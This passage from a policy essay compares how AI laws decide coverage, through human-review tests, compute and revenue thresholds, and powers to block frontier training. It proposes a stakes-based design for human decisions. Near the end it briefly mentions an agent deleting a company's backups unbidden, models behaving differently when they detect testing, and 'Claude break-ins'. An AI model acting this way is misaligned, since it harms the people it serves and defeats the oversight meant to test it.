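Under the draft, adding a human reviewer also has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change what the system is for. Human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems, so it would be odd if a company could escape those duties by fulfilling one of them. In the draft's example, a ranking tool remains high-risk even though its users are free to review and override its recommendations, because its scores are a primary input to their decisions.

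Human involvement can matter in one respect, as evidence a provider may use to show that the system's task is procedural or preparatory. Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026) identifies closeness to the final decision as the deciding factor for preparatory tasks. Several human steps between the software and the decision might therefore support an exemption, but a recruiter who simply confirms the software's recommendation would not.

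### How much influence counts

Human involvement matters much more under the Colorado, California and GDPR rules, because they depend on how much the software contributes to each decision. Zweifel-Keegan explains the two American tests. Colorado's law covers software that "materially influences" a decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. California's rules cover software that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning the business uses the output to decide without human involvement.

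For human involvement to count in California, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If the supermarket's recruiter fails any of these requirements, California treats the decision as if no human had been involved.

Article 22 of the GDPR seems to set the narrowest test, because it applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. But in the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted it more broadly than many companies had expected. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

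The court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores. If only the bank's final step had counted, applicants would have had little protection, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have been responsible for the refusal.

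By the same reasoning, a company that sells scores for job applicants could be making automated decisions about them, even though a recruiter at the supermarket signs the refusals. The judgment left open how heavily the decision-maker must rely on the score. It also concerned two separate companies, so a supermarket that built its own ranking tool could argue that its case was different, although the effect on an applicant would be the same.

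The three tests can give different results for the same software. The table shows the likely outcomes for the supermarket's tool if the supermarket is large enough for California's rules and Colorado adopts its current draft rule, described below:

| What the recruiter does | Colorado | California | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the software rejects everyone outside the top 100 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
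| Approves the ranking without opening any files | Presumed covered | Covered | Probably covered |
| Opens the top 100 files and usually follows the ranking | Presumed covered | Probably not for those 100, but covered for the other 900 | Depends on how strongly the recruiter relies on it |
| Reads all 1,000 files, decides, then checks the ranking | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

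Under the AI Act, the tool would be high-risk in every row.

The case in the third row is probably the most common in practice. If a recruiter carefully reads 100 of 1,000 ranked files, the ranking alone determines the outcome for the other 900 applicants. The recruiter can still honestly say that they make the hiring decisions, and a company that counts only the files its staff open will conclude that it has a human decision-maker, even though it has one for only a tenth of the applicants.

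CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, wants Colorado to raise its threshold, which it complains is significantly lower than California's. A lower threshold covers more harmless software, but California's approach gives businesses a much stronger reason to add a reviewer, because a business with genuine human involvement has none of the duties that come with automated decisions. This works well if the reviewer is effective. If the reviewer is ineffective, the law still covers the business, but the business may believe it is exempt and tell nobody about the software.

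### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's attorney general is writing rules to explain "materially influence". According to the law firm Seyfarth, the August draft offered two standards and asked the public to choose between them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* supported the higher one, which requires the output to be a "substantial factor" in the decision. The lower one would have covered any influence that was more than trifling.

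The October draft adopted the higher standard but kept a presumption about when software meets it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a later submission from the Chamber, describes how Rule 6.1 works. The state presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if it was about the person concerned, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome. The presumption applies if the recruiter sees that an applicant ranked 740th and then rejects them.

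The supermarket can rebut this by showing that it consistently applied a fixed cut-off. This presumably counts because a requirement such as a driving licence would have decided the case whatever the ranking. It can also show that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information about the applicant, or use other evidence from the time of the decision, such as notes the recruiter made before seeing the score. An explanation written after a complaint would be much less convincing.

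Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A competent recruiter and an accurate tool will often agree because both are right, so a rule based on agreement "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". Crenshaw adds that the presumption discourages companies from having humans review decisions and conflicts with the statute, which requires that an output actually affect the outcome.

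The point about correlation is correct. Suppose the recruiter chooses 60 people for interview without seeing the ranking, and 42 of them are in the tool's top 60. In a similar round with the ranking visible, the number rises to 57. The presumption would apply to all 57, but about 42 of them would probably have been chosen anyway, so the tool's influence is the difference of about 15.

But only the supermarket can run that comparison. A rejected applicant doesn't know whether the recruiter read their CV, made notes or looked at the score first. A presumption determines which side must produce evidence, and it makes sense to choose the side that has it. Without the presumption, the attorney general would have to prove what a recruiter was thinking, and almost any company with a reviewer could deny that its software mattered.

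The Chamber would replace the agreement test with factors such as the reviewer's authority, understanding of the subject and independent review of the information. That would bring Colorado's rule much closer to California's. It would also make the outcome depend on reviewers' assigned duties, which a company can easily write into a job description.

Consumer groups think the draft is already too generous to companies. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, submitted comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. They called the rules a positive step but said companies could use some provisions to evade responsibility. Their representative, Kara Williams, told the October hearing that many of the draft rules would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility".

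To use Colorado's rebuttal, a company first judges for itself whether its evidence shows that its software had no material influence, much as an AI provider judges its own system under Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act. If the company concludes that the software had none, it doesn't have to tell applicants about the software or explain a refusal. Applicants are then unlikely to complain, so the attorney general may never examine the evidence. Colorado could reduce the problem by making companies register such conclusions, as the EU does for exempt systems.

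A tool can also avoid the rules by fitting a list of excluded functions. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* notes that the August draft excluded tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review, but that a recruiter who hires from the top of a ranked list would trigger the presumption. A seller therefore has a reason to replace the ranking with summaries.

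If a recruiter read only a three-line software summary of each application, a bad summary could ruin someone's chances. It might mention a two-year gap in employment but leave out that the applicant was caring for a parent. The software would have given no score or recommendation. Canada's federal rules avoid this problem in government decisions by covering systems that only summarise a file.

The Colorado Attorney General accepted comments on the draft until the hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw reports that the office intends to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". A company that wrongly believes its reviewer is making the decisions would probably not be an early target.

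### What reviewers do

These tests assume that a person who can overrule software will do so when it is wrong. Records of real decisions give the most direct evidence on whether people do. In 2014 Poland introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Job centre staff could change the category, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found they did so in only about 0.6% of cases.

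Time records can be even better evidence that a review is nominal. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims in two months after a computer system flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, whereas three minutes per claim would have taken 15,000 hours. Cigna disputed the reporting and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine procedures.

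A doctor can't read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Under California's test, a reviewer who took that long might understand the output and have full authority to change the decision, but could not have analysed the output together with other relevant information. The Cigna system reportedly compared codes for diagnoses and treatments, so reviewers can become nominal even when the technology they are supposed to check is far simpler than a modern AI model.

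A low rate of disagreement is weaker evidence that a review is nominal than a review time of one second. If a tool makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases, a perfect reviewer overrules it 50 times, or 5%. A reviewer who overruled 50 cases at random would have the same rate but catch only two or three of the mistakes. To tell these reviewers apart, someone has to know which recommendations were wrong, and researchers can arrange that in advance in an experiment.

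Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose job candidates with and without simulated AI recommendations. The researchers controlled the quality of the CVs and varied the candidates' apparent race. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants followed them in up to 90% of cases.

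This is close to the supermarket's situation, and it is a serious problem for rules that rely on a reviewer to catch discrimination. The participants could reject every recommendation and showed no racial preference of their own in the comparison, yet most adopted the software's preference. But they were not hiring for real jobs, and a recruiter who has to work with the new employee might be more careful. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand raised participants' chance of choosing candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes by 13%.

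Professional experience alone does not make someone an effective reviewer. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported on an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. Their own biases also affected their decisions, so replacing the discriminatory system with a fair one reduced gender bias but did not remove it.

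In one study of radiologists, experience helped them resist wrong suggestions, but even the very experienced ones misclassified most of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

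Reviewers do better in some workplaces. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) examines an American child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced incorrect risk scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. They had information independent of the score, including what the caller had told them.

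That probably explains much of the difference. A recruiter who sees only a score and a summary has nothing to compare them with, while one who reads the application first can notice when the score makes no sense. The order of work may therefore matter more than the reviewer's title. Although none of the three influence tests requires it, an employer could also add a few deliberately wrong scores to the queue and count how many the recruiter catches, provided it corrects them before they affect anyone.

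### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's decision-level rule for hiring software, Local Law 144, has been in force since 2023, longer than any other law in this comparison except the GDPR. An employer may not use an automated tool to choose among candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and, at least ten business days before using the tool, tell candidates about it. Penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

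The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. A tool meets the city's narrow definition of this only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors. The supermarket could say that its recruiter gives equal weight to the ranking, the applicant's experience and their availability. The law would then not apply, and nobody outside the company could easily show that the recruiter relied mainly on the ranking.

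For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as job seekers would, to test what the law had achieved in its first months. The investigators found 18 audit reports and 13 notices about automated tools. Fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit.

Two years into enforcement, the New York State Comptroller audited how the city was applying the law. The audit, published in December 2025, found that the responsible department had received only two complaints about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, staff misdirected 75% of them. Someone who suspected a violation would have had trouble reporting it, and most applicants had no way of knowing that a tool had assessed them.

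The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The gap suggests that weak enforcement accounts for part of the law's poor results. The auditors recommended that the city look for violations more actively instead of waiting for complaints, and the department largely accepted their recommendations.

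The 373 employers without a published audit could have had very different reasons for not publishing one, so these figures don't show that most New York employers are breaking the law or avoiding it. Some may not use hiring software, or may use it only for tasks such as scheduling interviews. Others may have a tool that scores applicants but really do give its scores too little weight for the law to apply. Some may have changed how they describe their recruiters' work to avoid an audit, and some may be ignoring the law.

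A missing notice is even weaker evidence than a missing audit, because employers can notify candidates by post or email instead of on a website. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so an outsider can't tell a violation from a case where the law doesn't apply. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" to reflect this uncertainty. The state auditors' 17 cases were also only potential violations.

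To prove evasion, an investigator would need to know which software an employer uses, what its recruiters see and how often they depart from the ranking. The city could get some of this from the companies that sell the software, which know their customers. It could also require every employer that uses a scoring tool to file a short statement, including those that consider themselves exempt. An employer with an empty web page would then either have no such tool or have failed to file, and the city could find out which with a single request to the software's seller.

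## Combining the two thresholds

Lawmakers can combine a threshold for models with a threshold for decisions, as the EU and South Korea have each done in a single law. Other proposals use compute only to select models for testing, regulate the company instead of the model, or let officials stop a model before its release.

### One model under both sets of rules

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A software firm uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and the supermarket chain buys the tool. The model is above the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, and the tool is in Annex III, so all three companies will have duties once the postponed rules for high-risk uses apply.

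South Korea's law, which took effect on 22 January 2026 (International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*), has a similar structure. One part covers "high-performance AI", which starts at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute (Cooley, 2026). The law firm ZwillGen reports a second condition, that operating the system may pose systemic risk. The other part covers "high-impact AI", meaning systems in listed fields that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim gives recruitment and loan screening as examples. A system can belong to both categories and have both sets of duties (Stimson Center, *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*).

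| | Model developer | Maker of the hiring tool | Supermarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Assess and reduce systemic risks; give documentation to firms that build on the model | Check the tool's data for bias; write instructions; design it for human oversight | Appoint a competent overseer; monitor the tool; tell applicants about it |
| South Korea | Take safety measures, if the model may pose systemic risk | Explain results; protect users; provide for human intervention; keep records | Unclear |

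For this arrangement to work, each company needs information from the one before it. Under the AI Act, the developer must describe the model's abilities and limits to the software firm, though it may protect its trade secrets. The software firm must then tell the supermarket how accurate the tool is and how to interpret its scores. If the supermarket notices a risk, it must inform the software firm.

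A model update can introduce bias that no one detects. Suppose the software firm tests its tool in January on 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex, and finds no bias. In March the developer updates the model, and the tool begins to rank the woman lower in 120 of those pairs. The developer doesn't notice because it tests for risks from weapons and cyberattacks, and neither does the supermarket, which never sees two applicants who differ only in sex. The software firm would notice if it repeated its test, but it may not know that the model has changed enough to require one. A contract could require the developer to announce every update and the software firm to repeat the test each time.

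The developer is also the only company likely to know how many hiring tools use its model. If 500 employers bought these tools, the same bias could shut a woman out of jobs across a whole region. Each employer would see only its own rejections, and each software firm only its own customers.

South Korea's law has an additional problem, which is that it may not cover the supermarket. According to Shin & Kim's summary, the law applies to companies that develop AI and to companies that provide products or services using it. This clearly includes the maker of the hiring tool, but may not include an employer that only uses the tool on its own applicants. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026), a South Korean news report, gives a similar criticism by Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, who thinks it is unclear who has which duties and that people have too little means of redress when an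 AI system acts directly and causes an accident.

South Korea has enforced its AI law lightly so far. The ministry in charge rejected calls to suspend the law's duties but promised to suspend fines temporarily (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, had already described the law's regulatory functions under the draft decree as "largely symbolic".

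The Korean list of fields is easier to extend than the European one. In CSET's translation of the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a presidential decree can add any other area because of its significant impact on life, physical safety or basic rights, whereas the European Commission can add uses only within its eight existing areas.

Members of South Korea's parliament introduced nine bills to amend the act in the six weeks to 3 August (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would let the state designate models that seriously threaten national security or public safety, much as the European Commission can designate models below its compute threshold. Another would extend the law to cover software that assigns work to employees and manages them. A third would make companies set limits in advance on what an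 AI agent may do. Together they would extend both parts of the law, which suggests that lawmakers must keep revising each threshold even when a law has two.

### Compute first, tests second

The EU and South Korea apply the two thresholds side by side. Heim and Koessler recommended a two-stage filter in which training compute determines only which models to test, and the test results determine which safeguards the developer needs.

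The second stage spares harmless models from expensive safeguards, but it cannot find a dangerous model that the first stage missed. Suppose the compute threshold selects 80% of dangerous models and the tests detect 90% of those. The filter as a whole finds:

0.80 × 0.90 = 72%

If lawmakers lowered the threshold until it selected 95% of dangerous models, the filter would find about 86% of them, but many more harmless models would also have to be tested. The first threshold should therefore be low, and the first test should be cheap.

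In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn that applying the law to any model with dangerous abilities, instead of using a compute threshold, would give developers a reason not to look for them. A company that never tested its model for biological knowledge would never find out that the law applied. They add that dangerous traits are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. In a two-stage filter, a developer above the compute threshold has to test its model regardless of what it expects to find. It could still test badly, which is a reason to have outsiders do the testing.

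A fixed first stage also selects more models every year, which is one reason the Center for Data Innovation wants a definition of "frontier" that moves. The simplest version would set the compute threshold at a tenth of the largest training run. If the largest run today uses 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁶, and a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ is covered. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, the threshold will rise to 1.6 × 10²⁷ in two years. A company that trained the same model then would have no duties, even if the model could still help someone make a weapon. A moving threshold selects models with new and poorly understood abilities well, but a law also needs a fixed test for dangers that experts already know about.

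The AI Futures Project has suggested using measured capability to adjust the rules themselves. One option in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) would require companies to spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that they publish. The government would measure progress with an index like Epoch AI's and raise or lower these minimums accordingly. Companies could then not speed up merely by finding a more efficient training method, because the minimums would rise in response.

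In the long term, Lifland and colleagues prefer a limit on risk, which independent assessors would estimate for each company. Their example is a 1% risk per month of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, which adds up to about 11% over a year and is hardly safe. Much would also depend on the assessors, since nobody has a reliable way to tell a 1% risk from a 3% one. The group concedes that this option is subjective and more vulnerable than the others to an incompetent or malicious government.

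### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than models or uses. Their sample law applies to any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies with banks, which regulators supervise as a whole because a failure inside a bank can quickly make a sound product risky. Regulators approve drugs individually, by contrast, because a pill seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

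Some dangers at an AI company don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a training method. A company might own a capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows about them, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone. It might also run hundreds of small models as a team, each well below any compute threshold. Supervising the company as a whole would cover all these dangers.

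It would also prevent most ways of avoiding a compute threshold. A company that distils a large model into a small one, or lets a small model reason for longer, still spends its research budget. Regulators would not have to decide whether a fine-tuned model is new, because the company could report regularly on everything it trains and uses.

A company could evade a spending test most obviously by splitting itself up. Three subsidiaries that each spend $400 million would all fall below the threshold, even though the group spends $1.2 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that there are so few frontier AI companies that a sham split would be easy to spot.

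They have less to offer against dangerous models from smaller companies, and admit they have no "very good answer". If the computation for a dangerous ability costs $1 billion today and efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the same ability will cost about $28 million in two years. They expect that society would then need stronger defences, and perhaps restrictions on who may have such models. Their proposal is also not meant for narrow tools like the bank's loan program, which they leave to other rules. The research group LawAI objects more generally that advanced models are set apart by their own characteristics, since the organisations that make them vary considerably.

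SB 53 already mixes the two approaches, because its heavier duties depend on the company's revenue as well as its model's training compute. The law counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a company can't avoid these duties by splitting its business. But a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing could train a model well above the compute threshold, use it only for research, and never have to publish a safety framework.

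The strongest advocates of revenue tests want them for this reason. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests in AI start-ups, so it gains if laws exempt them. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) makes the firm's case that a company with high revenue can afford lawyers and auditors, while a start-up may have spent everything it raised on training.

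Their case against thresholds based on training cost is the more persuasive part. They describe a small model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning one of Meta's open models on reasoning from a larger DeepSeek model. By their estimate, the final training run cost less than $1,000, but all the research behind it at both companies cost closer to $1 billion. A law that counted only the final run would exempt almost anyone, and one that counted all the research would count other companies' spending against a start-up.

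Revenue avoids that accounting problem, but it measures a company's ability to pay for compliance rather than the danger of its models. The size of the revenue limit also matters a great deal. Appenzeller and Perault think a Colorado proposal with a $5 million limit would have covered many start-ups, and they mention with approval a Texas proposal with a $100 billion limit, which would exempt nearly every AI developer in the world. According to the legal publication Lawfare, start-ups dispute that revenue exemptions spare them higher compliance burdens.

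| Test | Routes it closes | Routes it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI research | Distillation, extra inference, many small models | Splitting the company; recording research as some other expense |
| Revenue alone | Disputes over what a model cost to train | Living on investors' money; keeping the best model for internal use |
| Compute and revenue together, as in SB 53 | Splitting the company, since affiliates count | All the routes around compute, plus low revenue |

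The last row shows that when a law joins tests with "and", a company can escape it by failing only one of them. A law that applied to companies above either a spending or a compute threshold would be much harder to avoid, although it would cover more companies that pose little danger.

### Power to stop training

Most of these laws rely on disclosure, and none of the three American state laws requires an official's permission to train a model. On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation that would go much further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had moved in this direction in June, when its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed government authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. At the time, Amodei wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says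 government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Under the November outline, a company would assess the risks whenever it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would then examine the model. If it posed an unacceptable risk to the public, officials could block its release, internal use or further training. Outside evaluators would work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei's condition that blocking decisions follow a defined process, "to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

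The outline also includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to help develop later ones. Under a 90-day rule, if a model finished training on 1 March, staff could not use it for that research until 30 May, though they could continue using an older model. The delay would give testers time to find a fault before it could spread to later models. Anthropic itself has adopted a 14-day version.

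Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that Amodei now prefers to limit the overall pace of progress by capability rather than by the compute that companies use for research. A company could continue past a capability limit if its safety and security had improved enough. Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, compares the resident evaluators to bank examiners. He thinks the power to block training would come close to requiring a licence to train.

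David Sacks objected to the outline's cost for smaller firms and said it could not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reply in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that safety advocates have long worried about small models, because people can download them and remove their protections. Exempting those models would address Sacks's complaint about cost but not the advocates' worry, and no choice of threshold can satisfy both.

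In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports the tests, the evaluators and the power to block, but considers the waiting period too short. In the AI Futures Project's model, a 60- to 90-day wait would delay AI that can automate all AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. In August, the group had suggested a wait of perhaps nine months, and it wants a pause followed by an agreement with China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

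Those projections are very uncertain, and the longer delays assume that the waiting period applies to every small improvement. But the outline mentions only models with "significantly greater capabilities". Under that wording, a company could release ten updates, each 3% better than the last and none significant on its own, and end up with a model 34% better. To prevent this, the law would need to compare each model with the last one that had completed the wait.

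Lifland also doubts that decisions to block a model can avoid contested judgement, given how little experts know about measuring the risks, but prefers officials' judgement to that of the companies, which have money at stake. Wrongly blocking a safe model causes a costly delay, but the company can finish the training later, whereas officials who allow a dangerous model may not get a second chance. This is therefore one of the few model-level decisions with a strong case for erring on the side of caution.

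Amodei would let states pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Liability usefully supplements either kind of threshold, because a court can hold a company responsible however much compute its model was trained with, and whether or not the decision is on a list of high-stakes decisions. But courts act after the harm, and no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic.

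The outline is not yet a bill. VandeHei and Allen observed on 2 December that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject, and that the president could still veto any that the new Congress passes.

### When a person should have to decide

Even a law with all these powers would not settle whether a human must make decisions about loans, jobs or benefits. The usual answer is that it depends on the stakes, and people give three different reasons for this.

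One argument for having a person make each decision is accountability. An applicant can ask a loan officer for reasons, and the bank can dismiss an officer who keeps refusing people unfairly. This is a good reason to name somebody who answers for the results, but a weaker reason to have a person make every decision, since a regulator can also hold the bank accountable for its program. If a bank makes an officer sign 400 refusals a day, the officer may just take the blame for errors that nobody could have caught at that pace.

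Another reason is that people can correct errors. An officer may know that an applicant's income fell because of parental leave, while the program recorded only the drop in pay. Correcting such errors depends on the officer having information the program lacks and enough time to use it.

The third reason, irreversibility, is the strongest justification for having a human decide in advance instead of relying on an appeal afterwards. An appeal can restore a wrongly revoked parking permit, but someone wrongly deported to a country at war may be dead before the appeal begins.

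Others would start from capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that legislators cannot foresee what increasingly general models will do, and that users can seldom detect a dangerous trait a model acquired in training. A capable agent with access to a company's email, payments and backups might delete the backups to save space. Nobody would have listed deleting backups as a consequential decision, yet it could destroy the company. The Claude break-ins also began without anyone deciding to attack a real business.

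For this reason, a list of decisions is not enough, but capability alone cannot determine which actions need approval. If an agent took 5,000 steps a day and a person spent ten seconds approving each, the work would take almost 14 hours. Somebody would have to judge the stakes to pick out the few steps that could do serious damage, such as deleting data or sending money.

The most serious objection to requiring a human to decide is that the human may decide worse than the program. Suppose a bank's program refuses 4% of creditworthy applicants and its loan officers refuse 7%. Requiring the officers to decide would produce 300 more wrongful refusals for every 10,000 creditworthy applicants. Requiring a human to decide would also slow every decision, and in an emergency room the delay could kill patients.

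Comparing average error rates is not enough, though, because the program might make most of its mistakes about the same group, such as recent immigrants, and repeat them at every branch. Officers' mistakes vary more, so a person whom one officer refuses might succeed with another. The rates themselves may also be wrong, because a bank rarely learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. If good records do show that officers make more mistakes than the program and spread them no more fairly, the bank would do more good by spending the money for human decisions on testing and appeals. The case for a human decision is strongest when an error would be grave and permanent and the person deciding has an independent way to notice it.

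### An illustrative design

One way to combine the two measures is to let the stakes determine whether a person must decide, and the model's tested capability determine how much independent evidence that person needs. No law works this way, and the figures here are invented.

The stakes would come first:

| Possible harm of a wrong decision | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Small, or easy to correct | The system |
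| Serious, but correctable in time | The system, with an appeal to a person |
| Serious and hard to reverse | A person |

The relevant capability is how well the model can persuade someone of a wrong answer. General ability would be a poor substitute, because a more capable model is usually right more often, while its remaining mistakes may be harder to notice. To measure persuasion directly, testers could give trained reviewers 200 recommendations that the testers know to be wrong, each with the model's explanation, and count how many the reviewers accept:

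| Wrong recommendations accepted | Evidence the person must have |
|---|---|
| Under 10% | The original file |
| 10% to 40% | The file, read before the recommendation, and one key fact confirmed by an outside source |
| Over 40% | All of that, and a second person who decides without seeing the recommendation |

When a bank uses AI to recommend whether and when to repossess a house, a person must make the decision, even if the program is tiny, because the harm is serious and hard to reverse. If the program only compares payments with a schedule, that person needs only the original file to check the recommendation, since an officer can repeat the calculation and reviewers accept few of the program's wrong answers.

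The bank then switches to a frontier model that writes a fluent two-page argument for each repossession. In tests, reviewers accept 60% of its wrong recommendations. If the model recommends 1,000 repossessions a year and 50 are mistaken, officers who relied on its explanations would approve 30 of the mistakes. The design instead requires them to read the payment record first, confirm the borrower's income with the employer and get a second decision from a colleague. If officers then caught 90% of the mistakes, five families would wrongly lose their houses instead of 30. The checks would add 45 minutes per case, which is 750 hours a year, or 30 hours for each house saved. Officers might also reject some justified repossessions, but the bank could reopen those cases.

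The same frontier model could write slogans without anyone's approval. The design would do nothing about the Claude break-ins, because no one was waiting to make a decision when they happened.

Combining the thresholds also keeps some of the weaknesses of the existing laws. A bank could describe a repossession as a routine step after an earlier automated decision. A model might behave differently when it detects a test. Few banks could afford to repeat the persuasion test after every update, so most would depend on the developer or an independent laboratory to run it and share the results, just as the supermarket depends on others to test its hiring tool. A result from general office work might not apply to mortgages, so the bank should also test its own officers with planted errors.
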